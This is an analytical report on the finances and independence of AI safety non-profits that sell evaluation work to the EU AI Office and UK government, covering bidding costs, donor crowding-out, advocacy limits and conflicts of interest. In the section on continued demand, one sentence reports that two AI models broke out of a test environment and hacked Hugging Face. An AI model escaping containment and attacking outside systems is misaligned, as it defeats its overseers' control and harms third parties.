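An organisation pays for its bids whether or not they succeed. The imaginary institute in the first example made a surplus of €20,000 on a €200,000 contract. If its bid took 15 working days at €680 a day, the bid cost €10,200. If one such bid in four succeeds, the institute spends €40,800 on bidding for each contract it wins, which is about twice its surplus.

The expected gain from a single bid is:

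Expected gain = (chance of winning × surplus on the contract) − cost of the bid

The expected value of each bid is (0.25 × €20,000) − €10,200, a loss of €5,200. The institute would need to win 51 per cent of its bids to break even.

The table compares this with three other kinds of bid. The working days are assumptions, and the chances in the first and last rows are calculated as if all bidders were equally likely to win. The first row uses the Commission's minimum of three candidates for a contract of this size. The last row uses the 18 bids that DSIT received for the contract that went to Rethink Priorities, with £5 million converted to €5.75 million.

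| Kind of bid | Income if it wins | Days per bid | Chance | Bidding cost per win | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small contract, alone | €60,000 | 5 | 1 in 3 | €10,200 | 17% |
| Full tender, alone | €200,000 | 15 | 1 in 4 | €40,800 | 20% |
| Partner in a consortium | €300,000 | 8 | 1 in 4 | €21,800 | 7% |
| Very large contract, alone | €5.75 million | 40 | 1 in 18 | €489,600 | 9% |

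With a surplus of 10 per cent, only the consortium partner and the bidder for the very large contract would cover their bidding costs. If every bid took twice as long, neither would. The consortium partner spends less on bidding because the leader writes most of the bid, which is another reason for a small organisation to join a consortium.

Practice lowers these costs, since a bidder can reuse CVs, project descriptions and management plans. A consultancy that bids every week can also spread the cost of failed bids over many contracts. A non-profit that bids once a year has to charge more for each contract, which lowers its price score, or use donations to make up the difference.

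### Late payment, overheads and overruns

Winning a contract creates a cash problem. The payment terms for lot 1 are not public, but the chatbot contract, with reports due in months 5, 12 and 18, is a rough guide. Suppose an organisation has a €150,000 contract on those terms, spends €8,333 a month, and gets no advance. Each payment covers the months since the previous report and arrives when the Commission approves the new one, 30 days after delivery.

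By month 13, just before the second payment, the organisation has spent about €108,000 and received about €42,000. It needs €67,000 of its own money to keep paying salaries. If the Commission rejects the second report once and takes the full 75 days, the gap grows to €79,000, more than half the value of the contract. A subcontractor may have to wait another month for the contract holder to pass the money on.

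FAR.AI took in $15.7 million more than it spent in 2024, so it could easily cover such a gap. An organisation whose director works without a salary would probably need a donor to provide a reserve, and many donors would rather pay for research.

Overheads can turn an apparently profitable contract into a loss. If an organisation charges €150,000 for a year of a specialist's time but its full cost is €200,000, donors pay the remaining €50,000. Bidders for service contracts can set their own overheads, unlike most recipients of EU grants, but the scoring formula rewards low prices. This can lead to what researchers call the "starvation cycle". *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, a review by de Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking of research on how non-profits' sources of income affect each other, describes how funders expect low overheads, non-profits cut their administration to match, and the funders then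 come to regard those unrealistic figures as normal.

Some organisations undercharge governments on purpose. FAR.AI offers discounts to public bodies and allows free work for governments when it supports the mission and staff have time, according to its policy page, *We are committed to transparency*. This may be a good use of donations, but donors are then funding the government's work, and the contract does not improve the organisation's finances.

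A fixed price also covers less of an organisation's costs as they rise. An organisation that budgets €100,000 a year for salaries over three years, but has to raise them by 5 per cent a year, will spend €315,250, about €15,000 more than it receives, unless the contract allows the price to rise. AI companies compete for the same specialists, so raises of that size are quite likely.

Still, a signed contract makes income easier to predict. An organisation in lot 1 knows roughly what it will earn for three years if it delivers the work. Grants can be much less regular. Open Philanthropy made two general support grants to GovAI in November 2024, worth $400,000 and $600,000, then made the much larger grant three months later.

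### Measuring dependence on a few payers

Researchers often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to measure how concentrated a non-profit's income is. To calculate it, they square each payer's share of total income and add up the results. An organisation with a single payer scores 1, and one with many payers who pay equal amounts scores close to 0.

Suppose an organisation receives €1.2 million from one donor and €0.3 million from another. Their shares are 80 and 20 per cent, so the index is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The table shows how the index changes when the organisation adds a contract. In the last column, the index includes only the surplus on the contract, which is again 10 per cent.

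| Income | Largest payer | Index | Index with only the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two donors | First donor, 80% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Two donors and a €150,000 contract | First donor, 73% | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Two donors and a €1.5 million contract | Government, 50% | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Even the small contract considerably lowers the usual index of income concentration. The large one lowers it further, but makes government the biggest source of income. With these two donors, the index is lowest, at about 0.40, when the contract is worth roughly €1 million. Above that, a larger contract makes income more concentrated again.

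The index makes contracts look more useful than they are because it counts all income equally. Most of a contract's price is already committed to the work the buyer ordered, so the organisation cannot use it to replace a lost donation. If we count only the surplus, the €150,000 contract barely changes the index, and the €1.5 million contract changes it only as much as the €150,000 contract did when we counted its full price.

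If the first donor leaves, an organisation with no contract has €300,000 left for its own programme, which used to cost €1.5 million. With the small contract it has €315,000, and with the large one €450,000. The organisation with the large contract still has an income of €1.8 million, but it would have to abandon 70 per cent of its own work.

The surplus-only figures somewhat understate how much security contracts provide. A contract that pays its full share of rent and accounting costs leaves less for the remaining donor to cover, and it keeps some specialists employed while the organisation looks for new money. A grant for a specific project has the same weakness as a contract, so an organisation with many restricted grants is also less secure than its index indicates.

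### Are non-profits with several sources of income safer?

*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* makes the usual argument for diversification, that having several funders helps an organisation attract staff, stay independent and cope when funding conditions change. In Nonprofit Quarterly's *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health*, Chiako Hung and Mark Hager, who study non-profit finance, give the example of an organisation that may collapse if it loses the government contracts that provide all its income. If private grants provided half its income, the loss would be serious but the organisation might survive.

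Hung and Hager also combined the results of earlier studies in a 2019 meta-analysis. On average, non-profits with more diverse income were in better financial health, but the association was small. It also doesn't prove that diversification improved their finances, since a well-run organisation may find it easier to attract several funders.

A little diversification may provide most of the benefit. In Ruvinsky's *Put at Least One Egg in Another Basket*, the consultant William Foster comments on a 2009 study by Deborah Carroll and Keely Jones Stater and concludes that diversifying the first 5 or 10 per cent of income matters most. The €150,000 contract in the example above would provide 9 per cent of income, which is within that range. Foster also points out that 90 per cent of the non-profits that reach $50 million get 90 per cent of their money from a single source. Organisations seem to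 grow large by becoming very good at raising one kind of money.

Selling services to governments takes different skills from raising donations, such as pricing work, reading contracts and tracking hours. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Truth or Consequences* describes an analysis in which some diversity of income was good for non-profits, but too much could raise their costs and reduce their profitability. A non-profit's main source of income predicted its profitability better than the number of sources did. Philanthropy is still the main source for FAR.AI and GovAI.

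Portfolio theory, developed for investors, predicts that diversification makes income steadier but lower on average. Mayer, Wang and colleagues (2014) tested this on non-profits in *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Expected Revenue and Volatility* and concluded that we should not assume this trade-off.

These findings apply only loosely to AI safety organisations. The studies compare established non-profits in fields where income changes fairly slowly, whereas GovAI's spending almost doubled in a year. They also measure income diversity with figures like the concentration index, which do not separate money an organisation can spend freely from money already committed. It is reasonable to expect a small benefit from a first contract, but the research gives no reason to expect much further benefit from a fifth.

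### Do donors give less when the government pays?

A contract could weaken an organisation's finances if donors decided it no longer needed their money. Economists call this crowding out. The opposite, crowding in, happens when public money encourages donors to give, perhaps because they take it as a sign of quality.

Estimates of how government funding affects donations depend heavily on the method. In laboratory experiments, participants divide a small sum between themselves and a shared cause, which also receives money from a "tax". De Wit and colleagues report that when the tax rises by $1, voluntary gifts fall by $0.64 on average (95 per cent confidence interval $0.58 to $0.70). Outside the laboratory, the effect almost disappears. *Crowding out in context*, a set of slides on the same research, reports that donations rise by about $0.06 on average for each extra dollar of government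 support.

Arjen de Wit and René Bekkers calculated these averages in their 2017 meta-analysis, *Government support and charitable donations*. About two-thirds of the estimates they collected were negative, so crowding out occurs in many settings even though the average outside the laboratory is close to zero. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations* also finds little evidence for crowding out overall.

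The difference between the two averages would matter a lot to a small organisation. The €150,000 contract produces a surplus of €15,000. If donors reacted as people do in the laboratory, they would give €96,000 less, leaving the organisation with €81,000 less for its own work than if it had never bid. If they reacted as donors do outside the laboratory, they would give about €8,000 more, and the organisation would be about €23,000 better off.

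AI safety donors may resemble participants in laboratory experiments more than most donors do. De Wit and colleagues explain that ordinary donors know very little about how much government money a charity receives, while participants in experiments are told the exact amount and are among only a few donors. The AI safety field also has few large donors, and they employ professionals who read budgets. Many of these grant-makers ask how much more money an organisation can use, a question that also appears on the Manifund page on SaferAI, and a contract could reduce that amount.

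But a professional grant-maker should also notice that a contract pays for extra work and leaves the original funding gap almost as large as before. If donors reacted only to the surplus from the contract, they would cut their giving by less than €10,000, even at the laboratory figure. An organisation can make this reaction more likely by showing contract costs separately in its budget, so that donors don't mistake €150,000 of sales for spare money.

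Some donors may move to other causes without giving less overall. A research note from ERNOP (2026), a European network of philanthropy researchers, reports that total donations do not depend on the level of government spending, but that more donors support causes such as the environment and culture in countries that spend more on health and social protection. Something similar could happen within AI safety if the AI Office paid for model evaluations and donors turned to work that no government buys. The field might benefit, but an organisation that specialises in evaluations would lose donations.

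Studies by James Andreoni and Abigail Payne, which de Wit and colleagues review, found that American and Canadian charities put more effort into fundraising when they received less government money. In a team of ten, a government contract could reduce fundraising, because if the director spends the spring managing it, nobody may be writing grant applications.

Donors can also encourage diversification. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund introduced matching pledges, partly to spread the field's funding more widely (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*). An applicant can agree to receive some of its grant only if it raises outside donations, which the fund then matches at a set rate. At a rate of one to one, €75,000 in new donations brings in €150,000 in total, and the organisation does not have to deliver a service in return. The scheme matches donations, so contract income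 would presumably not count.

### Reputation, access and skills

The best argument for contracts is that they bring benefits beyond those shown in the accounts. A contractor in lot 1 works with the AI Office on risk models and thresholds that outsiders may never see, and its staff learn what evidence a regulator needs. It can also name the Commission as a client, and donors may take the Commission's willingness to pay as evidence that the work is useful.

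Research on other charities gives some support to this last point. De Wit and colleagues report that Garth Heutel found a stronger positive link between government funding and donations among young charities. Donors know less about a young charity, so they learn more from its government support. This could apply to SaferAI, which started in 2023, and FAR.AI, which started in 2022.

The timing of large AI safety donors' grants suggests that they did not need the signal. FAR.AI secured its $30 million in 2025, when the AI Office was still choosing its contractors or had just chosen them. Coefficient gave Epoch AI $8.5 million in April 2025, three months before the Commission began accepting bids. Epoch's much larger grant came after it had won its contract, but Coefficient was rapidly expanding its AI funding by then, which may be enough to explain the larger grant.

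Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, allocated most of the roughly $125,000 he had left to give away to SaferAI, and explained why on its Manifund grant page. He praised its reputation in risk management and its connections with policymakers, but worried that rapid growth would strain its inexperienced leaders. He did not mention contracts, and wrote that he had no significant relationship with the team. FAR.AI later led the consortium that SaferAI joined, so SaferAI's new source of income came through someone who had already funded it.

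GovAI gained access to officials without depending on contracts. According to GovAI, one of its directors helped write the Code of Practice, other staff advised the Commission's Joint Research Centre on the scope of the AI Act, and it lent researchers to DSIT. The British minister for AI spoke at one of its events in November 2025. Philanthropy paid for nearly all of this, and most of GovAI's funding up to that point had come from a single donor, according to its *Conflict of interest*. GovAI also turns down donations from for-profit organisations, so governments are one of the few kinds of new funder open to it.

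Contracts give an organisation a record of paid work, which public buyers ask for and donations cannot provide. De Wit and colleagues describe a "Matthew effect", in which one grant leads to another and successful applicants pull further ahead. Pattern Labs' series of British contracts fits this description.

However, a record is only valuable to an organisation that intends to keep bidding. FAR.AI's work on lot 1 should end around the start of 2029. Any organisation that has hired specialists for that work will then need another contract or a donor willing to take over their salaries.

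## Do contracts tie organisations to government priorities?

A government contract gives the buyer control over the work it pays for, including the subject and usually the results. The buyer has much less control over the rest of the organisation, provided the organisation can afford to lose the contract. GovAI could lose an equal share of lot 1 with little effect. A small organisation that has hired half its staff for a ministry's project could not, so it would have a strong reason to please the ministry.

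### When a payer has power

The management scholars Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out the usual explanation in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). According to their resource dependence theory, no organisation produces everything it needs, so those who supply the rest can make demands. A payer has more power the larger its share of the organisation's income, the freer it is to decide who gets the money, and the fewer other payers the organisation has. It has less power when few other organisations can supply what it needs.

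By these criteria, a large donor has more power over most AI safety organisations than any government does. It may provide 80 per cent of an organisation's income, it can decline to renew a grant without giving reasons, and there are few other donors. A government usually provides a much smaller share and has to follow procurement rules. Once it has signed a contract, it has to pay for work that meets the specification, though it owes the supplier nothing more when the contract ends.

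Donors and ministries also want different things.

| | Large donor | Ministry or AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes the work | Usually the organisation | The buyer |
| What the payer wants | Progress on a goal they share | Specified tests, reports and briefings by fixed dates |
| Who can publish the results | Usually the organisation | Usually the buyer |
| What might end the money | A change in the donor's views or wealth | An election, a budget cut or a new law |

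A government also has more power over a supplier it can easily replace. DSIT received 18 bids for the contract that Rethink Priorities won, so it could probably have found another supplier. DSIT said that only SaferAI could review its risk assessment methods. This gave SaferAI a stronger position, although its contract was much smaller.

Governments often depend on their suppliers too. In Judith Saidel's 1991 study of New York State, public agencies and non-profits reported almost identical levels of dependence on each other (cited in Chaves, Stephens and Galaskiewicz, 2004, *Does Government Funding Suppress Nonprofits' Political Activity?*).

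### The buyer chooses the subject

The AI Office divided its safety tender into lots that match its enforcement work. Four of them cover the risks that the Code of Practice singles out: CBRN threats, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. An organisation that worries more about a small group using AI to seize political power would find no lot for that. An organisation that wants to make models safer would not find one either, because the AI Office bought ways to measure risk rather than reduce it.

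Donors also choose subjects, and many publish lists of the research they want to fund. But they usually let applicants decide how to approach a subject, and donors who give general support let recipients choose the subject too. A contractor that loses interest in its lot after a year still has to deliver the remaining two years of work.

AI safety organisations also influence the government. People from GovAI and the KIRA Center helped to draft the Code, and many other AI safety organisations commented on it, so some of the government's priorities may have come from the field. Contractors in lot 1 also help the AI Office decide which scenarios to study and where to set thresholds, so they can shape the details of work they did not choose.

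Contracts can also change an organisation gradually, which may be harder to notice. Suppose an institute with ten researchers wins a three-year contract on cyberattacks and hires four specialists for it. When the contract ends, the director has to find new work for them or lay them off. The institute now has staff and a past contract in this field, so another cyber tender is the easiest to win. Within a few years, the institute could become a cybersecurity contractor without anyone deciding that it should.

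Government funding can also shift staff time to administration. Chaves and colleagues describe a study in Cuyahoga County, Ohio, in which non-profits that came to rely more on government money moved staff time and attention from services and advocacy to applying for grants, raising money and documenting the need for their services. In an organisation of ten people, managing the contract may well fall to someone who used to write about policy.

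### The buyer controls the results

Under the usual EU terms, the Commission owns what it pays for, and it is keeping the new tests in its safety tender private. Service contracts also normally bar the contractor from releasing confidential information without the buyer's agreement.

Suppose a contractor finds that a new model solves laboratory problems better than most virologists. If it had done the work on a grant, it could publish the result, warn other governments and take the credit. Under the contract, it reports to the AI Office, which decides what to do. The Office might negotiate with the model's developer for months before saying anything in public. If the contractor thinks this is too slow, it is less free to speak publicly about the problem than outside critics who know less about it.

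Secrecy harms some organisations more than others. A biosecurity organisation would probably keep the most dangerous details to itself anyway, but a think tank has influence mainly through what it publishes. If its best analysis goes into confidential briefings, legislators and journalists never see it, and donors may not know what work the think tank does.

Organisations can protect themselves to some extent by developing their main tools before they sign a contract. Under the usual terms, SecureBio would keep its existing Virology Capabilities Test, but not any new test it wrote under the contract. A donor that pays for the first version of a tool may therefore do more for an organisation's independence than one that later covers a loss on the contract.

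So far, these limits affect only a small part of the field's work. Lot 1 pays for the equivalent of three to five people across six organisations. The rest of their staff can publish as before, but must take care not to reveal what colleagues learned under the contract.

### Do funded organisations criticise less?

Contractors might also censor themselves. A director who hopes to win the next tender may soften a report on the AI Office's mistakes, even if no official has asked for this. Self-censorship leaves little evidence, so researchers usually look at whether government-funded organisations are less politically active than others.

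Chaves and colleagues explain why the answer is not obvious. Some non-profit leaders fear losing their funding if they speak out, although punishment seems to be rare. Others misunderstand the law. In a survey of American non-profits in 2000, 68 per cent of executives believed that they could not lobby if they received government money. They could, as long as they paid for the lobbying from other sources.

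But government money also gives organisations reasons to be more active. They can lobby to protect or increase their funding, and officials who rely on their services will hesitate to punish them.

To find out which effect is stronger, the researchers first used a 1998 survey of 1,236 American religious congregations, covering eight political activities such as lobbying, registering voters and organising demonstrations. After allowing for differences such as size, location and theology, they found that congregations with government funding were more likely to engage in each activity. The difference was statistically significant for four of them. For demonstrations and marches, the odds were about three and a half times those of other congregations.

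The second dataset covers non-profits in Minneapolis and St Paul from 1980 to 1994, starting with 229 organisations. The researchers compared how many organisations lobbied in the years after receiving public money with how many lobbied in the years after receiving none.

| Period in which they lobbied | Had public money at the start | Had none at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–1984 | 35% | 13% |
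| 1984–1988 | 33% | 16% |
| 1988–1992 | 25% | 20% |
| 1992–1994 | 40% | 17% |

These differences could simply mean that active organisations are better at getting public money. The researchers therefore allowed for size, age, field of work, community involvement and, where they had the data, earlier lobbying. Of their 12 estimates, three showed that government funding increased lobbying and nine showed no clear effect in either direction.

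The study is reassuring but leaves out much of what matters here. It mostly recorded whether an organisation was politically active, not how active it was, and did not record what the organisation said. A contractor that lobbies for a larger evaluation budget would count as active even if it had stopped criticising the AI Office. The study also excluded organisations whose main purpose is political. The researchers expected the same result for those but did not test it. Most organisations in the sample received less than two-thirds of their income from government, so the study shows little about extreme dependence.

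European data are less reassuring. Among non-profits in the EU's Transparency Register, where lobby groups report their spending, those that get more of their income from national governments tend to spend a smaller share of their budget on lobbying EU institutions. With other differences held constant, the predicted share falls from 35 per cent for an organisation with no national funding to about 23 per cent for one funded entirely by national governments. Funding from the EU itself makes no clear difference.

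Part of this may simply reflect a larger total budget. Suppose an organisation spends €350,000 of its €1 million budget on lobbying and then wins a €200,000 contract. If it spends the new money on the contract and lobbies as much as before, lobbying falls from 35 to 29 per cent of its budget. However, in the data, organisations with 10 per cent more public money also spend slightly less on lobbying in absolute terms, by about 0.9 per cent.

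The American and European results could both be right, since public money may rarely stop an organisation from lobbying but still lead it to lobby somewhat less. No one has done a similar study of AI safety organisations, and the AI Office's contractors started work less than a year ago.

### Rules against advocacy

Governments sometimes restrict advocacy openly. In February 2016, the British government announced that from May, a clause in all new and renewed grant agreements would stop charities from using grant money to influence Parliament, the government or political parties. Researchers and charities protested that this might stop experts from telling ministers what they had found. The government first said that the clause would not apply to research council grants, then paused it in April before it took effect across government. In December it published new grant standards, which still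 banned using grant money for lobbying but allowed activities such as giving evidence to parliamentary committees.

The clause covered grants, not contracts, so it does not show how a similar rule would affect a contractor. It would not have limited what charities did with other income, but the American survey suggests that some organisations would have misunderstood it and stopped speaking out altogether.

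Contracts can restrict criticism too. In 2018, The Times reported that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions had barred at least 22 organisations that ran employment programmes from attracting adverse publicity to the minister. The department replied that the clause was standard and did not stop them criticising its policies. An organisation that wants to keep commenting on AI policy should check for such a clause before bidding.

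Chaves and colleagues describe an American organisation for children with learning disabilities that received more than $4 million from the state and wanted to campaign against cuts in the state's spending. Its leaders assumed that it could not do both, so they split it into one part that kept the contracts and another that campaigned. A large AI safety organisation could do the same, but a team of ten would struggle to pay for two boards and two sets of accounts.

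### "Safety" becomes "security"

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on risks such as weapons development, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said the institute's work would not change.

The published contracts mostly support his claim. Before the name change, DSIT had bought evaluations of cyber, chemical and biological risks from companies such as Trail of Bits and Deloitte. None of its 18 known contracts was mainly about bias. The five contracts it awarded after February 2025 are worth about £11.1 million, more than the combined value of the 11 it awarded before that month. There is no sign that it cancelled a contract because of the new name.

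The change from a safety institute to a security institute may have affected organisations that never won a contract. A non-profit that studies discrimination by AI systems could have hoped to sell its work to the safety institute, but had much less reason to approach the security institute. It could still sell its work to the AI Office in Brussels, where lot 5 of the tender covers discrimination.

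Organisations that study loss of control were better placed. Less than five months after the change, Rethink Priorities won its £5 million contract, which includes tests of how well models act without human help. But these organisations may now have to present their work differently. An evaluator could describe the same test as checking whether a model might escape human control or whether a criminal could use it to attack a bank. If only one description attracts money, organisations may eventually design their tests to fit it.

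### The European Parliament's dispute over money for NGOs

In Brussels, politicians have argued over whether non-profits should receive public money for advocacy. The dispute began with LIFE, the EU's environment programme, which gives about 30 environmental groups operating grants worth roughly €15 million a year. Conservative members of the European Parliament accused the Commission of paying these groups to lobby for its own climate policies. In November 2024, the Commission told the groups not to use the grants for lobbying. In April 2025, it acknowledged that some of their work programmes had included "undue lobbying activities".

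The Parliament's environment committee rejected a motion against the LIFE funding by a single vote on 31 March 2025. A week later, the European Court of Auditors reported that public information on EU funding for NGOs was incomplete and unreliable. In June, the leaders of the Parliament's political groups agreed to set up a working group to examine the funding.

None of this appears to have affected any AI safety organisation's contract. The Commission opened its safety tender for bids in July 2025, during the dispute. Conservative politicians objected to grants that supported an organisation's own campaigns, whereas a contractor delivers a service the Commission asked for.

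The operating grant gives an organisation the most freedom to choose its work, but is also the easiest for politicians to attack. Ralph Kramer, whom Chaves and colleagues cite, argued that governments have less control over non-profits when they pay for services than when they give grants. That seems wrong for the contracted work, because a buyer specifies what it wants in great detail. It is more convincing for the organisation's other work, since a buyer that has received the tests it paid for has little reason to care what else the contractor publishes.

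The dispute could still harm contractors in the long run. If the Parliament demanded more scrutiny of all payments to NGOs, the Commission might find it easier to hire a consultancy instead. An organisation that both campaigns for stricter AI rules and earns money from enforcing them would be an obvious target for that scrutiny.

### Will the Commission keep buying?

The AI Act is the best reason to expect lasting demand. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can now fine providers up to 3 per cent of their global turnover or €15 million. The Commission needs good evidence to defend such a fine in court, and it will need new tests as models improve. The Parliament and the member states would have to change the Act to end these duties.

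Recent events have made AI safety work look more urgent. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). A government would have found it harder to announce cuts to AI safety spending that month.

The budget is less certain. The European Commission's *Digital Europe Work Programme 2025-2027* (2026) provides about €3.2 billion over three years, including €1.3 billion for the main programme. The rest goes to separate bodies for supercomputers, cybersecurity and chips. The programme's budget lines for AI procurement are much smaller.

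| Year | AI procurement | Main programme | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | €28.05 million | €435.6 million | 6% |
| 2026 | €59.2 million | €422.3 million | 14% |
| 2027 | €27.2 million | €448.0 million | 6% |
| Total | €114.45 million | €1,305.9 million | 9% |

It is unclear how much of the €114 million is for enforcing the AI Act. If the whole €9.33 million safety tender came from the 2025 line, it used a third of it. But the Commission buys many other AI-related services, such as a €4 million support service for the European Digital Innovation Hubs, which help small companies and public bodies adopt technology.

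Enforcing the AI Act is one of the programme's stated aims, but not one of its large expenses. The budget table in the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Implementing Decision amending Implementing Decision C(2025) 1839* (2026) allocates €272.2 million to the innovation hubs and €120 million to a digital model of the Earth, and does not list the AI Act as an item. The allocation for the hubs is about 29 times the Commission's estimate for the safety tender.

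The Commission also moves money while a programme is running. In October 2025, it cut several activities and cancelled two work strands to pay for new priorities. Those listed in its announcement include support for an alliance on self-driving cars, digital identity wallets and a platform for investment in affordable housing. These changes did not visibly affect the safety contracts, which the Commission was awarding at about that time. A follow-up tender that is only planned would be much easier to cut.

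The current programme is the last one under the 2021–2027 EU budget. In July 2025, the Commission proposed merging Digital Europe into a new European Competitiveness Fund from 2028, with about €51 billion for digital technology over seven years. That is several times Digital Europe's current budget, but the proposal does not guarantee any particular sum for AI Act enforcement. The member states must agree on the overall EU budget unanimously, and the Parliament must approve it. The current contracts should be safe because the Commission has already committed the money, but they end around the start of 2029. Contractors will need to know well before then whether there will be another tender.

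The EU's growing priority of keeping sensitive AI work under European control could help some European organisations. The Commission restricts certain AI activities under Digital Europe to organisations based in and controlled from the EU or a closely associated country. It argues that foreign governments could force their own companies to hand over sensitive information. The same argument could apply to risk models for biological weapons. If the Commission imposed such a restriction on its next safety tender, FAR.AI, SecureBio, METR and Epoch AI might be unable to bid, and SaferAI would face much less competition. GovAI could also be excluded, because the United Kingdom is not associated with Digital Europe.

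### The AI Office hires its own experts

The Commission can also employ the people whose work it now buys. The responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told the Parliament in a reply that the AI Office had more than 140 staff before its enforcement powers took effect, over 40 of them in its safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Stan put the number in the unit at 36 in late July 2026, possibly because the two sources counted different groups. Most people in the unit had technical backgrounds.

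More staff are due to arrive in 2027. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) is a call for about 40 contract staff, including technology specialists, lawyers, paralegals and people to organise enforcement. The technology specialists will write and run model evaluations. The Commission wants expertise in the subjects of lots 1 to 4, among others.

At €150,000 per specialist per year, the €9.33 million safety tender covers about 21 people for three years. If the AI Office filled all 40 posts, it would add nearly twice as many, though some would be lawyers and administrators.

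However, the posts depend on the 2027 budget and on the new long-term budget from 2028. Applicants must be EU citizens who speak two EU languages, which excludes many British and American specialists. The first contract lasts only a year, although the Commission can extend it to a maximum of six years. These terms may not appeal much to an evaluator who could earn more at an AI company.

New staff may even lead the AI Office to buy more. Some of the posts involve procurement and contract management, and experts inside the office could write better specifications and check the results. UK AISI had a strong technical team early on, yet DSIT has signed outside contracts for it worth about £27 million, more than three times the estimated value of the AI Office's tender. Governments may stop buying routine tests that their own staff can run, but they will probably still need laboratories, large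 groups of participants and rare expertise.

Other EU bodies are also testing models, according to *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, is comparing Chinese models with American and European ones on its own secure computers. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is testing a couple of Chinese models and has access to advanced models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The AI Office could ask either body for help without running a tender.

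For now, they compete only partly with AI safety organisations. An official told Politico that safety and security were not the main focus of the Joint Research Centre's tests. The two bodies are also building a shared platform, due by the end of 2026, for sectors such as energy, finance and health to try out AI tools on mock networks, though it could later overlap with the evaluation software in lot 6.

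### Several payers instead of one

Supporters of contract income can reply that an organisation with several public buyers and several donors is freer than one that depends on a single donor. Resource dependence theory supports this, because each payer provides a smaller share of the income and the organisation has more alternatives. Kramer also listed diverse income among the things that protect non-profits from government control.

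The organisation in the earlier example has €1.2 million from one donor, €0.3 million from another and a €150,000 contract. It has far more reason to worry about offending its main donor than about offending the ministry. If the ministry objects to a critical report and refuses to renew the contract, the organisation loses a surplus of €15,000 and has to find new work for one specialist, whereas it loses €1.2 million if the main donor objects and withdraws its funding.

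A €1.5 million contract would give the ministry much more power. If the contract ended, the organisation would lose only €150,000 that it could spend freely, but about nine people would lose their jobs unless it found other work for them. A director might change a report to avoid those job losses. The surplus therefore greatly understates the buyer's influence. The concentration index can mislead for the same reason, because a large contract may spread income more evenly while making half the staff's jobs depend on one government.

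Having several buyers only helps if their priorities do not all change at the same time. In June 2025, less than four months after the British change, the US government removed the word "safety" from the name of its own AI institute. An organisation that sold only to these institutes would have faced the same pressure from both. The AI Office helps offset this risk because the AI Act sets its tasks, which a minister cannot change by announcement.

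Donors also tie organisations to their priorities, since several of the largest funders share the same backers. A contract from the European Commission makes an organisation more independent, even if the sum is small, because the Commission does not share those donors' views or depend on their wealth.

The organisation also has to be able to turn down contracts. This is easier if it has reserves, its staff can move to other projects, and it can comment on policy without the buyer's permission. Contracts rarely provide these things. An organisation with no other income would have to accept the next contract largely on the buyer's terms, while one with a few years of general support could wait for a tender that suits it.

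## Can one organisation work for the regulator, for AI companies and for a cause?

Under EU law, an organisation can work for the Commission, for AI companies and for a cause at the same time, as long as its other activities do not threaten its impartiality on the Commission's contract. Some contractors already combine two of these roles. SecureBio is writing private biology tests for the Commission under lot 1 of the safety tender, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names it as one of the company's evaluators. METR advises the AI Office and has staff working inside Anthropic.

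### What counts as a conflict

The legal term for this problem is a "professional conflicting interest". Under the 2024 Financial Regulation, as set out in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Professional conflicting interests*, a bidder has such an interest if its past or current professional activities affect, or might affect, its ability to do the work in an "independent, impartial and objective manner". The interest does not have to be financial.

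A conflict of interest does not rule a bidder out of every contract, unlike fraud and the other exclusion situations in Article 138 of the regulation, reproduced in the European Economic and Social Committee's *Non-exclusion Document*. A consultancy that is a poor choice to advise on AI rules may still be a good choice to build a chatbot.

Bidders normally state in their signed declarations whether they have a conflict of interest, and the Commission considers this when it checks their experience and staff. If a conflict could harm the work, the Commission can reject the bidder for lacking the professional capacity for the contract. A bidder can try to prevent this by keeping staff who work for AI companies off the project, or by giving up a client until the contract ends. Competitors who think the Commission has overlooked a conflict can object before it signs the contract, or go to the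 EU's courts. Outsiders can complain to the European Ombudsman, who can only make recommendations.

The European Ombudsman's 2020 warning, which came up again in the dispute over the Code's consultants, was about BlackRock, the world's largest investment manager. In July 2019, the Commission invited bids for a study on adding environmental, social and governance factors to EU banking rules. It received nine offers and chose BlackRock, which the Ombudsman noted was the only large investment manager among the bidders. Members of the European Parliament and a coalition of campaign groups objected that BlackRock had investments in banks and fossil fuels, according to Fortune (2020). BlackRock replied that its advisory unit had consulted widely, including with academics and civil society.

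Emily O'Reilly, the Ombudsman at the time, did not find maladministration, and BlackRock kept the contract. But she called it "questionable" for the Commission to conclude that it had no legal grounds to exclude the company. She found the guidance for Commission staff seriously inadequate and the legal definition of a conflict too vague to help them. In the European Ombudsman's *Ombudsman criticises Commission following BlackRock contract inquiry* (2020), she asked the Commission to consider stricter rules. The Commission replied in April 2021 that it might require bidders to disclose conflicts, according to Agence Europe's *‘BlackRock’ case, Commission responds to European Ombudsman’s recommendations*.

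The definition in the 2024 regulation is clearer, but it sets no limit on how large a client may be or how recent the work, so officials still have to judge each case. The AI Office's safety tender came after the new rules, and the Commission chose both METR and Wavestone, a Microsoft partner, so it evidently did not think ties to AI companies were disqualifying by themselves. It is unclear what either organisation declared.

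### An evaluator that also works with AI companies

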